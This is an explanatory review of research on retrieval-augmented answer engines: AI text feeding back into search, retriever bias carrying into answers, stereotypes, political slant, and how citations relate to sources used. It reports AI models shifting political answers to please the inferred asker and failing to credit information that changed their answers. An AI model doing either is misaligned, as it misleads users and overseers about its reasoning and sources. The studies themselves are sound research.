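Much of this research responds to a worry about a feedback loop. In this loop, retrievers favour AI text, so answer engines use and cite it. People and companies turn the answers into new pages, which search engines index and retrievers also favour. Human writing would have less influence on the answers with each round. The argument depends on every step, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

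*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The estimate is based on a sample of 5.1 million pages and corrects for errors in the detection software. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them and 11.6% on those with the most, so a search engine that gives weight to links would tend to filter out some AI text.

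Embedders trained mainly on labelled pairs favour AI text over equally good human text. It is harder to say whether live retrievers do, because general-purpose embedders vary and the companies behind the large answer engines do not publish enough about their ranking.

Answer engines cite AI-generated text, but estimates of how much differ widely. Allaham and Diakopoulos classified about 16% of the cited pages they could read as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, report 38.9% for ChatGPT in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Druck and Smith mostly asked for comparisons of things like products and brands, a subject with a lot of marketing content, and they counted pages of mixed authorship as AI text. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about public affairs and health, left out uncertain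 cases, and used a detector that missed about three in ten articles from sites known for AI text.

At least one engine seems to add a preference after retrieval. Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* that Google's AI Overviews cited AI-generated documents more often than human-written ones at the same search rank. Most of the difference came from citations to pages outside the search results they had recorded, so the ordinary ranking cannot explain it.

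The evidence is weakest for the step from answers to new pages. Nobody knows how many pages repeat an answer engine's output. Druck and Smith, of the marketing firm Graphite, could identify which cited pages were probably AI-generated, but not which ones a model had written from its own earlier answer.

Chen and colleagues simulated what could happen if that step were common by repeatedly adding AI answers to their collection and letting the system retrieve from the result. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results, but by then they had added about 50 AI documents for every question, enough to fill the whole list. Answer accuracy stayed about the same, while the retrieved documents became more alike. Questions that the models got wrong tended to stay wrong, because the documents with the right answer sank in the ranking.

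Druck and Smith measured the loss of variety directly. In each round, a model answered a question ten times from the retrieved pages, and they turned one or more of the answers into online articles that it could retrieve in later rounds. For comparison questions, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named the same items. When asked for the best Twitch streamers, the model at first gave varied lists, but after five rounds all ten answers named the same streamers. One streamer who had been in half of the answers was now in all of them, and another who had appeared often no longer appeared.

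About 80% of the 1,528 simulations ended in collapse. In the most realistic version, where the new articles had to compete with the original pages in a search, the share of 742 comparison questions with collapsed answers still rose from 7% to 74%. There was no collapse without the new articles.

Druck and Smith also found that AI authorship itself had little effect on what the model cited. In a test where all the pages were in the prompt, the model cited articles based on its own answers 38.9% of the time, other AI pages 9.4% and human pages 7.4%. After they controlled for eight quality ratings, basing an article on the model's own answer raised its citation rate by 26 percentage points, while AI authorship added nothing. A loop could therefore start even if the retriever had no preference for AI text, as long as pages based on the model's earlier answers kept appearing in its prompt. Filtering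 out AI text would not fully prevent this, since a person might write up a chatbot's recommendations in their own words.

Both simulations left out new human writing, and both added articles written to answer the exact question the system would face next. The real web changes more slowly and from many sources. If the loop were already strong, AI text should be growing faster among cited pages than on the web as a whole. Druck and Smith's figure for ChatGPT rose by 3.8 points in about five months. At the 8.1 points a year that Visokay and colleagues estimate, the web's share would have risen by about 3.4 points in that time. The two studies used different detectors and sets of pages, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too small to suggest that retrieval is speeding up the spread of AI text.

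## How a skewed ranking changes the answer

A retriever's bias affects users only if it carries over into the answer. A model could largely ignore the documents and answer from its training, or simply repeat the top document. To measure how much bias carries over, researchers change the mix of retrieved documents and record how the answers change. Most of these experiments are about gender and politics, where both documents and answers are fairly easy to sort into two groups.

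### Output bias and sensitivity

Output bias measures how far a system's answers lean toward one of two groups or views, on a scale from −1 to 1. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) score each answer 1 if it favours women or conservative views, −1 if it favours men or liberal views, and 0 if it favours neither, then average the scores. (This is not the Kim of Kim and Diaz.) Suppose a system answers 100 questions such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" If 75 answers name a man and 25 name a woman, the output bias is (25 − 75) / 100, or −0.5.

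The same score works for other parts of the system. Embedder bias is the average lean of the top document the embedder retrieves for each question. It includes any skew in the collection, so it doesn't show whether the collection or the scoring is responsible. The model's own bias is the lean of its answers when it gets no document at all. Kim and colleagues connect these quantities with a linear model:

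output bias = sensitivity × embedder bias + the model's own bias + error

Sensitivity is how much output bias changes when embedder bias changes by one unit. At a sensitivity of 1, a change in the documents carries over fully into the answers, and at 0 it has no effect. The error term covers everything else, such as irrelevant or badly written documents.

Leaving out the error term, the answers balance when the embedder bias equals the model's own bias divided by its sensitivity, with the sign reversed. For a model with a bias of −0.5 and a sensitivity of 0.8, the embedder bias must be 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, which means retrieving a document about a woman for about 81% of the questions. If the sensitivity is 0.3, the embedder bias would have to be 1.67, which is impossible because the scale stops at 1. Even if every document were about a woman, the output bias would still be −0.2. A neutral embedder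 would leave the output bias at −0.5 in both cases, so removing bias from the retriever does not by itself remove bias from the answers.

### Retraining the embedder

To test the linear model, Kim and colleagues retrained a small embedder, GTE-base, to favour documents about women or documents with conservative views. They varied the amount of retraining to make 60 versions for gender and 60 for politics. They picked 20 from each set, spread over the full range of bias, and paired each with six language models: three sizes of Llama 3.1, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Mistral 7B. Each of the 240 systems passed only the top document to the language model. The gender test had 145 questions that a man's or a woman's name could answer, and the political test had 200 questions with one liberal and one conservative option.

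Before retraining, the embedder leaned toward men (−0.25) and liberal views (−0.43). All six models leaned toward men on their own, with scores between −0.51 and −0.67. The Llama and Mistral models also leaned strongly toward liberal options, from −0.81 to −0.89, while the Gemma models were close to neutral. The political scores for documents are approximate because another model, GPT-4o-mini, labeled which way each text leaned. On a sample of political texts, its labels matched those of human judges 60% of the time, and the human judges agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

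The output bias of all six models rose roughly linearly with the embedder's bias. The embedder that balanced the answers was usually biased in the opposite direction from the model. On gender, the three Llama models needed an embedder bias between 0.32 and 0.38 for balanced answers. The largest of them has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and an embedder with 109 million was enough to offset its bias.

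Models were generally less sensitive to the documents on politics than on gender, and their sensitivity varied more. Llama 8B needed an embedder bias of 0.40 to balance its answers and Mistral needed 0.53, but a nearly neutral embedder, with a bias of 0.04, was enough for Llama 405B. Kim and colleagues suggest that larger models follow the supplied text more closely. Mistral leaned much further than the Gemma models but responded more to the documents, so a strong lean did not always mean low sensitivity. Qwen 2 7B, which they tested separately, had both a strong political lean and low sensitivity, and no embedder could balance its answers.

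The error term can be large. According to the equation, Llama 405B should stay near its own political bias of −0.81 with a neutral embedder, apart from error. But the output bias was −0.47 with the original embedder, which had a bias of −0.43, and zero with an embedder bias of 0.04. A straight line through those two points has a slope of 1 and puts the output bias at −0.04 for a neutral embedder. The error would then be about 0.77, almost as large as the model's own bias. The prompts may explain part of this, because the political prompt told the model to choose an answer based on the document when there was one, and the prompt without a document had no such instruction. An operator therefore cannot work out the right embedder from the model's own bias and has to test the complete system on sample questions and documents, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

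Retraining had little effect on retrieval quality. On seven standard search tests, the original embedder scored 0.526 for the quality of its top result. The versions retrained to balance the gender answers scored between 0.519 and 0.528, and those retrained to balance the political answers scored between 0.481 and 0.526. Shifting the query's vector toward the word "female" or "republican" takes less compute and could also change the answers, but it lowered these scores to between 0.37 and 0.51.

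Kim and colleagues tried random ranking, drawing the document from the embedder's top three or top eight and favouring higher scores, but the lean stayed the same because most of the top eight leaned the same way. An even mix would at best make the retrieved documents neutral, and most of the models needed documents that leaned the other way to give balanced answers. A system can therefore give equally useful pages equal exposure without balancing its answers, and vice versa.

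### Several documents at once

Most systems pass more than one document to the model. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extended the linear model to two, three and five documents by giving each position its own weight:

output bias = Σ (weight of position p × bias at position p) + the model's own bias + error

Each weight measures how sensitive the answer's bias is to the bias of the document in that position. Suppose the first position has a weight of 0.5, the second has 0.2, and the model's own bias is −0.3. If the first document is always conservative and the second always liberal, the output bias is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3, or 0. Swapping the two gives −0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3, or −0.6. The same two documents can therefore produce balanced or strongly liberal answers, depending on their order.

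Zhao and colleagues set the bias at each position directly instead of retraining an embedder. They kept each group's documents in a separate collection and retrieved candidates from both. For each position, they then chose the group at random with a set probability. An 80% chance of a conservative document, for instance, gives that position a bias of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. They tried 36 combinations of biases with two documents, 64 with three and 243 with five.

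They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen 2.5. The 200 political questions each had a liberal and a conservative option. The 220 gender questions each offered a man and a woman who both matched the description, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for a philosopher whose work had an impact. For each model, subject and number of documents, they fitted the weights on four fifths of the combinations and predicted the output bias for the remaining fifth.

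Zhao and colleagues measured the accuracy of the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. For politics, R² ranged from 0.899 to 0.987, and the predictions were off by 0.03 to 0.08 on average. For gender, R² was at least 0.987 for every model when the models received two documents, but with five documents it fell to 0.398 for Gemma. Gemma refused to answer about half of the gender questions when it received five documents, and they think this may partly explain the poor fit.

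Llama gave the most weight to early documents for both subjects, while Qwen weighted documents evenly for politics and gave more weight to later ones for gender. Each position had less influence as the number of documents rose. With five documents, some of the gender weights were negative, so a woman's biography in that position made the model slightly less likely to choose a woman. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated or conflicting information may be responsible. The equation cannot represent such interactions because it assumes that each document acts independently. A very small weight can also come out negative by chance.

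The weights carried over fairly well to new questions. Zhao and colleagues used the weights from one set of political questions to pick mixes of documents that should give zero output bias on a second set. When they tested these mixes, the answers were always less biased than with ordinary retrieval.

### When retrieval adds bias and when it removes it

Ordinary retrieval, with no attempt to control the mix, made the same models less biased on one subject and more biased on the other. This table gives the output bias, with the share of refused questions in brackets where it was above 5%:

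| Model | Politics, no document | Politics, one document | Politics, five documents | Gender, no document | Gender, one document | Gender, five documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.72 | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.073 | −0.80 | −0.664 |
| Qwen | −0.80 | −0.32 | −0.42 | −0.255 | −0.791 | −0.482 |
| Mistral | −0.225 (65.5%) | −0.32 | −0.365 | 0 (100%) | −0.782 | −0.495 |
| Gemma | −0.10 (89%) | −0.165 (15.5%) | −0.135 (33.5%) | −0.032 (96.8%) | −0.673 (14.5%) | −0.418 (53.6%) |

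The political collection held equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements, and the retriever leaned only slightly liberal, at −0.12. The documents were much more balanced than Llama's own answers. Llama chose the liberal option for 86% of the questions when it had no document and for 65% when it had one.

The gender collection consisted of Wikipedia biographies of historical figures, about three quarters of them men. The retriever increased this skew by putting a man's biography first for 90% of the questions. Llama chose a man 54% of the time on its own and 90% of the time when given one retrieved document. On both subjects, retrieval moved Llama's answers toward the lean of the documents, which reduced bias when the documents were more balanced than the model and increased it when they were less balanced.

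The scores for Mistral and Gemma are harder to interpret because a refusal counts as 0, the same as a neutral answer. Without documents, Mistral refused every gender question, so its score of 0 does not mean it had no preference.

Gemma's political score shows how much this can matter. Without documents, it answered only 22 of the 200 questions. Its score of −0.10 means it chose the liberal option 21 times and the conservative option once, a lean of −0.91 among the questions it answered. With one document, it answered 169 questions and chose the liberal option 101 times, a lean of about −0.20. The overall score moved further from zero even though the answers became much more balanced.

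Zhao and colleagues warn that a system could get the best possible score, 0, by refusing everything, and that even simple retrieval can make a model less likely to refuse. An operator that tests a model without retrieved documents may therefore find it cautious, while users who get the model with retrieval find that it answers nearly everything.

### Choosing documents to balance the answers

Once the weights are known, an operator can use them to choose documents. Zhao and colleagues built an algorithm called FARO that looks for the most relevant documents that keep the predicted output bias between −0.1 and 0.1. It does this by adjusting each document's relevance score:

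adjusted score = relevance − (μ / number of questions) × weight of the position × lean of the document

A document's lean is 1 or −1, and μ sets how strongly the algorithm favours one side. With 200 questions, a μ of −20 and a position weight of 0.5, every conservative document gains 0.05 and every liberal one loses 0.05. If the best liberal document for a question scores 0.86 and the best conservative one 0.80, the adjusted scores are 0.81 and 0.85, so the algorithm picks the conservative document. If the scores are 0.90 and 0.75, they become 0.85 and 0.80, and it still picks the liberal one. The algorithm therefore switches documents where the loss of relevance is small. FARO tries 81 values of μ, finds the best arrangement of documents for each, and keeps the most relevant one that meets the limit.

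The next table shows six of the 24 results. A relevance of 1 means FARO kept the most relevant of 20 candidate documents, and 0 would mean it chose the least relevant.

| Model and subject | Documents | Bias with ordinary retrieval | Bias with FARO | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, politics | 5 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.999 |
| Qwen, politics | 3 | −0.47 | 0.05 | 0.809 |
| Qwen, politics | 2 | −0.38 | 0.14 | 0.824 |
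| Gemma, politics | 2 | −0.145 | −0.155 | 1.000 |
| Llama, gender | 2 | −0.80 | 0.018 | 0.885 |
| Gemma, gender | 5 | −0.418 | −0.25 | 0.972 |

The predicted bias was within the limit every time, but the actual bias was within it in only 17 of the 24 cases. Four of the seven misses involved Gemma. On politics, the linear model predicted that Gemma's answers were already balanced enough, so FARO kept the most relevant documents and the bias hardly changed. With two political documents, Qwen's lean reversed and ended slightly beyond the limit on the conservative side. With Llama and Gemma, relevance fell more for gender than for politics because there were fewer biographies of women to choose from.

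Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether less relevant documents led to worse answers, and could not have with these questions, which have no single correct answer. The relevance figures therefore give only a rough idea of the harm to users.

FARO also balances answers across the whole set of questions, not within each one. It could meet its limit by supplying conservative documents about taxes and liberal ones about guns. Someone who asked only about guns would then see only one side, even though the system's overall score was close to 0.

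Zhao and colleagues use equal shares as the target because they designed their questions to favour neither option. They say that this target does not apply to questions in general. For example, if someone asks who led European armies in the 18th century, an answer in which half the leaders were women would be misleading.

Even some of the designed questions are not clearly neutral. One is about how animal agriculture affects society and the environment. The conservative option is that eating meat is a personal choice and that farming supports rural economies. The liberal option is that animal agriculture does significant environmental harm and that people need to eat more plants. A model might choose the liberal option because it is the only one that addresses the environment, which the score would count as political bias. Output bias measures how often the model chooses each side, but whether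 favoring one side is a fault depends on the evidence for each option.

### Accuracy for different subjects

A system can also be unfair by answering questions about some subjects less accurately than others. For example, someone might ask for an article on population trends in rural counties. If most of the available research is about cities, the retriever may find little on rural counties, or the model may write mostly about cities.

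*Who Benefits from RAG?* (Dehghan and McDonald, 2026) tested for such differences using Wikipedia pages on cities, geography and military history. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B wrote articles from their titles and, in a separate task, titles from their articles. The models worked either without retrieval or with ten documents from one of three retrievers. The researchers scored each result from 0 to 100 by how closely its wording matched the real page. They also divided the pages into four groups by each of four attributes: popularity, age of the subject, age of the article and first letter of the title.

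Retrieval raised the average scores. For articles about cities, Llama's average rose from 21.8 to between 28.4 and 29.0, depending on the retriever. But the gap between the best and worst groups usually widened when the models wrote articles. This table shows the gaps for geography:

| How the pages were grouped | Llama alone | Llama with retrieval | Gemma alone | Gemma with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
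| Articles, by popularity | 5.7 | 14.7 to 14.9 | 8.3 | 16.8 to 20.8 |
| Articles, by first letter | 3.6 | 7.0 to 8.4 | 4.0 | 8.9 to 12.4 |
| Titles, by popularity | 7.0 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 24.8 | 9.6 to 13.9 |
| Titles, by first letter | 4.1 | 4.0 to 9.0 | 20.7 | 12.8 to 13.2 |

Across all four ways of grouping the geography pages, the gap for titles was smaller with retrieval in 18 of 24 comparisons. Retrieval therefore does not always make a system less even, and its effect depends on the task.

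A title's first letter should have almost nothing to do with how well a model can write the article, so those rows show roughly how large a gap can arise by chance. There were only 144 geography questions, about 36 per group, and the best and worst of four small groups will nearly always differ. Retrieval roughly doubled or tripled the first-letter gap for articles, which suggests that it made scores more variable in general. The popularity gap was larger still, so popularity probably does matter, but less than the figures suggest on their own. The gap also does not show which group did worst, so these numbers alone are not enough to conclude that retrieval favours popular places.

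Dehghan and McDonald then checked whether models answered more accurately about groups whose documents were retrieved more often, were more helpful, or were reflected more in the answer. Accuracy rose with these measures in some cases and fell in others. They suggest that groups the model answers poorly about without retrieval have more room to improve, even when it receives few useful documents about them. Giving a group more exposure may therefore not be enough to improve the answers about it.

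Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) also found in *Does RAG Introduce Unfairness in LLMs?* that higher accuracy did not bring greater fairness. They gave Llama 3 8B a topic and two Wikipedia pages, one about a woman and one about a man, and asked which was relevant. When both were relevant, the model hardly favored either gender, with or without retrieval. When neither was relevant, simple retrieval cut the share of correct answers from 52% to 22%, and the lean toward women grew from 0.06 to 0.17. Wu and colleagues compared six methods on gender and on whether the person was European, and the most accurate method was not the fairest in any of their eight tests.

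### Stereotypes in retrieved text

Other researchers have tested whether retrieval makes models more likely to express stereotypes, and their results conflict.

In *No Free Lunch*, Hu, Guan and colleagues (2024) tested two Llama models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on collections in which 0% to 100% of the documents were unfair. One collection contained school records altered so that every girl had a high reading score and every boy a low one. Making 20% of the documents unfair was enough to produce biased answers, and bias generally grew as the share rose. Unfair documents about one group could also affect answers about another. For example, GPT-4o's answers about race became more biased when the documents about nationality were unfair, even though all the documents about race were fair.

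Removing every unfair document did not fully solve the problem. All four models still made less fair predictions from the school records than they did with no documents. Hu and colleagues suggest that the added text makes models more confident. In their question-answering test, the models chose "I do not know" less often, even when it was the right answer, and chose a stereotyped answer more often. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar fall in refusals. Of the changes Hu and colleagues tried, summarising the documents before passing them to the model reduced bias the most, while reranking made little difference.

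*Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (2026) found that retrieval usually reduced stereotyping. Parihar and Cheng gave Llama 3 8B five passages from either Wikipedia or a large web collection. On a combined test of ten kinds of stereotype, the model's bias score fell from 2.72 to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with web text. The score fell for nine of the ten kinds and rose for stereotypes about social class. They ran each test only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

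Differences in the documents probably explain much of the disagreement. Hu and colleagues deliberately supplied short texts closely related to the test questions, many of them biased. Parihar and Cheng used longer passages of ordinary text, which are less likely to contain the stereotype being tested. But *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often made small models less fair, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which belong to the same model families in which Parihar and Cheng saw an improvement. The choice of test therefore seems to matter as well as the choice of model.

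Asking the model to reason step by step removed the benefit. In Parihar and Cheng's test, this hardly changed the bias score without documents (from 2.72 to 2.77), but with documents it raised the score to 3.41 for Wikipedia and 3.53 for web text. Parihar and Cheng think that writing out a justification can strengthen a stereotyped association the model would otherwise have passed over. They prompted an older model to reason, so the effect may be different in newer models trained to reason.

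### Political slant and newer models

Retrieved text can also affect how an answer presents a dispute. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) tested this with academic articles about COVID-19, some of which promoted treatments such as hydroxychloroquine that health regulators had not approved. The researchers sorted the articles by patterns of vocabulary and gave passages from each type to four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The answers moved closer to the retrieved articles in wording and meaning, and closer still when the prompt described the articles' outlook and told the model to reflect it.

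This result partly follows from the instructions. Even the ordinary prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text, so a model that followed this instruction would sound like its source. Similar wording also does not prove that an answer endorses a treatment. But the experiment shows that an operator's instruction to rely on the documents can turn a slanted collection into slanted answers, even if nobody intended it.

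Balancing the documents may not be enough to prevent this. In *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,907 sets of three news articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. For each set, they wrote a question that any of the three articles could answer, gave a model all three, and checked which facts it used. They focused mainly on facts that only one side reported and that could sway a reader, even if true.

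Five models repeated such facts from some sides more than others, although every side was in the prompt. Lai and colleagues then tested six newer or larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found them no less biased. The side a model favoured most changed between generations. Four methods for reducing the bias worked largely by shortening the answers, so they removed useful facts along with the slanted ones. People often disagree about whether a fact is slanted, so the labels are uncertain. However, Lai and colleagues' automatic labeller matched the majority view somewhat better than a typical annotator did.

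The linear model can describe such a result by giving the language model a bias of its own, but it does not explain how the language model selects facts. It is also a limited guide to current products because Kim and Zhao and their colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, and nobody seems to have published a test of the equation on a current frontier model. Their systems chose a name or one of two options, while an answer engine writes several paragraphs and can present both sides. Newer models could be more sensitive if they follow supplied text more closely, as Kim and colleagues' explanation for Llama 405B would suggest. But each document could matter less in the longer prompts that answer engines use.

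A model's own bias may also vary with who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models without retrieval, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All six leaned left by default, scoring between −0.42 and −1.23 on a scale from −2 to 2. When the person asking was described as a conservative Republican, the models' answers moved to the right, and the models that leaned furthest left tended to move the most.

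If this also happens when a model is given documents, a single correction cannot suit every user. In the earlier example, an embedder bias of 0.625 offset a model's own bias of −0.5 at a sensitivity of 0.8. Suppose the model's own bias shrinks to −0.1 when the user appears to be conservative. With the same embedder, the output bias would then be 0.5 − 0.1, or 0.4. Conservative users would get answers that leaned clearly to the right, while the system would still look balanced in a test that didn't identify the user.

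## When a source is cited, used or needed

The researchers who measured bias could tell how much the documents changed an answer because they chose the documents. A reader of an ordinary answer sees only the links, which may not show where the answer came from.

A source is cited if the answer links to it, used if its content shaped the answer, and needed if the answer would change without it.

### How researchers measure credit

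Counting citations is comparatively easy, but the counts need cleaning. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) excluded numbered citations that pointed to no source and links to pages missing from the search log. It also merged web addresses that differed only in their tracking codes.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model used a document to write its answer, so researchers usually check whether the document supports the answer. They give an entailment model the document and a sentence from the answer, and it predicts whether the sentence follows from the document. A chat model can also do this. Selvam and Ghosh had a chat model choose between full support, partial support, no support and contradiction, and hid the titles, web addresses and publishers so that a famous name could not affect the result.

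The same check can evaluate an engine's citations. In a 2023 audit of four early answer engines, summarised by Martinez, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences that needed support, and that 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. But a supporting citation doesn't prove that the model used the cited page, because the model may have got the same fact from another page or from its training.

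Researchers test whether an answer needed a document by removing the document and generating the answer again. Answers vary by chance, so one rerun is not enough. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) generate four answers without the piece of information they are testing. They count the information as influential if the original answer agreed with it and at most one of the four reruns does. If three or four reruns still agree, they count it as not influential, and if two do, they leave the case out.

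Kim and Diaz's utility adds one document to an empty prompt, while removal takes one out of a full prompt. Shapley values, which come from game theory, cover everything in between. The researcher imagines adding the documents one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much the answer's score changes when each document arrives:

Shapley value of a document = average over all orders of (score just after adding it − score just before)

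### Three documents about one shoe

Suppose someone asks how much a maker's newest running shoe weighs, and the prompt contains three documents. A table on the maker's page lists the Heron at 260 grams and the Kestrel at 240 grams but doesn't show which is newer. A shop's page copies the table. A news item reports that the Kestrel has just replaced the Heron but gives no weights. The model's training ended before the Kestrel came out, so without the news item it treats the Heron as the newest.

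Given all three documents, the model answers that the Kestrel weighs 240 grams and links to the shop. The measures give these results:

| Document | Cited | Supports the weight | Answer changes if removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's page | No | Yes | No | 1/6 |
| Shop's copy | Yes | Yes | No | 1/6 |
| News item | No | No | Yes | 2/3 |

Removing either table alone doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the weight. Removing the news item makes the model answer 260 grams. Shapley values can be calculated by scoring the correct answer 1 and any other answer 0. The answer is correct once the prompt contains the news item and at least one table. Of the six possible orders for adding the three sources, the news item makes the answer correct in four, and each table does so in one. None of these measures can show whether the model read the weight from the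 maker's table or the shop's.

The copy also takes credit away from the original. Without the shop's page, the maker's page and the news item would each have a Shapley value of 1/2. The copy adds no information, but it cuts the maker's value to 1/6. If an operator paid sources by Shapley value, the maker would lose two thirds of its payment because a shop had copied its table.

The amount of computation is another problem. Three documents make 8 possible combinations, ten make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that the full calculation is feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns against treating documents as independent, because pages retrieved for the same query tend to overlap.

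Methods that need less computing power have drawbacks. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reports that removing one document at a time is reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate than Shapley values. *MaxShapley* (2025) splits the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point, so it can credit a source that the model didn't use. *ContextCite* (2024) estimates influence by removing different sets of sentences, which takes 32 times as much computation as writing the answer. It can also miss indirect influence. If an answer gives someone's year of birth and then their age, the age follows from the year already stated in the answer, so the method may not trace the age back to the page that gave the year.

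### Citations that fit an answer the model already had

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then search the prompt for a page to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. The model might cite a page that says Berlin is the capital, and the citation would be correct but wouldn't show where the answer came from. If the model only looks for a matching word, it might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife.

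Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was in the prompt, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained for RAG, on real questions typed into Google. They took short phrases from its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents. Then they ran the questions again to see whether the model would cite the altered documents for those phrases.

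When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was chosen at random. The rate was 57% if the model had judged the document relevant but had not cited it, and 55% if it had cited the document for something else. The 57% applies only to documents that the researchers had altered, though it is sometimes misread as the share of all citations that are unfaithful. The test shows that a stray phrase can attract a citation, but not where the model got the answer. Wallat and colleagues say that settling this would require examining the model's internal states.

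Zhou and colleagues tested newer models more directly. They asked eleven frontier models trivia questions, included a suggested answer from the user, and told the models to end by naming any information they had relied on. Nine of the eleven credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases in which it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases in which it had made no difference. GPT-5.5 did best, crediting it in 55% of the cases in which it had changed the answer and 23% of those in which it had not. Models may credit web pages more often than they credited these user suggestions.

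Training can make models better at crediting the information that influenced their answers. Zhou and colleagues used removal tests to identify what influenced a model's answers, corrected the final line of each answer to match, and trained the model on the corrected answers. They included retrieved passages, search-tool results and user suggestions. Their measure averages the share of influential items the model credits and the share of other items it leaves out, so guessing scores 0.50. Training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at crediting other kinds of information.

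It is debatable whether a model should leave out a citation to a page it didn't need. Zhou and colleagues think it should, because a link suggests that the answer depends on the page. If the model would have said the same thing anyway, a reader who sees the link can't tell that the model and the page agree independently. But a reader who only wants to check that Berlin is the capital can use any page that says so, wherever the model learned it. The strict rule would also deny a link to a newspaper that reported a scandal if the story has since become common knowledge. And in the shoe example, no citation for the weight could be faithful if a source counts as a cause only when removing it changes the answer. The answer needed neither table, and the news item doesn't mention the weight. A model could instead keep the supporting links and state separately which sources changed the answer.

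### Pages in the log without a link

Strauss and colleagues looked for the opposite problem, where a model reads pages but doesn't credit them. They analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025, collected by LMArena, a site where users compare two models' answers to the same question. They subtracted the number of pages cited from the number of relevant pages in the search log and called the difference the attribution gap.

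| Model family | Median pages in the log | Median pages cited | Answers with no page in the log | Answers with no citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 24% | 25% |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 | 34% | 92% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 2% | 11% |

Strauss and colleagues doubt that GPT-4o credits every page it reads, although its log makes it appear to. About 7% of its citations were to pages missing from that log, which suggests that OpenAI trimmed the log to little more than the cited pages. Perplexity disclosed far more pages and therefore shows a larger gap between pages read and pages cited, so a company can look better on this measure by disclosing less.

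The gap can also overstate the problem, because it counts every page in the log as consumed by the model, even if the page contributed nothing. The logs came through the companies' developer interfaces, so the consumer apps may have shown more or fewer links.

Still, the amount of credit for the same question varied widely between setups. Each additional page visited added between 0.19 and 0.45 citations, depending on the setup. Strauss and colleagues conclude that the number of links depends on design choices, not technical limits.

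A removal test could show which uncited pages mattered, but there is little evidence of this kind. *ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) describes one case, a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model had ten passages and could cite two. One of the cited passages had little influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output. This is limited evidence because the model was small, and the test counted changes in wording even if the meaning stayed the same. The cut-off for "influential" was also usually the median score, so about half the passages would normally pass it in any case.

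### Copies credited in place of the original

Neither support nor removal can tell an original article from its copy. That requires knowing who published first.

Live AI search tools do credit copies of articles. In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight of these tools, and they published the results the following month in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked it to name the headline, publisher, date and web address, for 1,600 queries in all. They meant the task to be easy, since pasting any of the excerpts into Google brought up the original in the first three results.

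The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and expressed doubt in only 15 answers. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages.

Some of the links went to republished versions. Perplexity Pro linked to republished versions of three of the ten *Texas Tribune* articles, although Perplexity had a partnership with the paper. *USA Today* had blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but ChatGPT still linked to a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Licensing deals didn't guarantee accuracy either. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI, and gave no web address for it.

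These error rates are weak evidence of how accurate everyday answers are. People rarely ask a chatbot to trace a quotation, the researchers ran each query only once, and the products have changed since. The problem with copies is likely to last longer, because it arises whenever a republished page ranks above the original.

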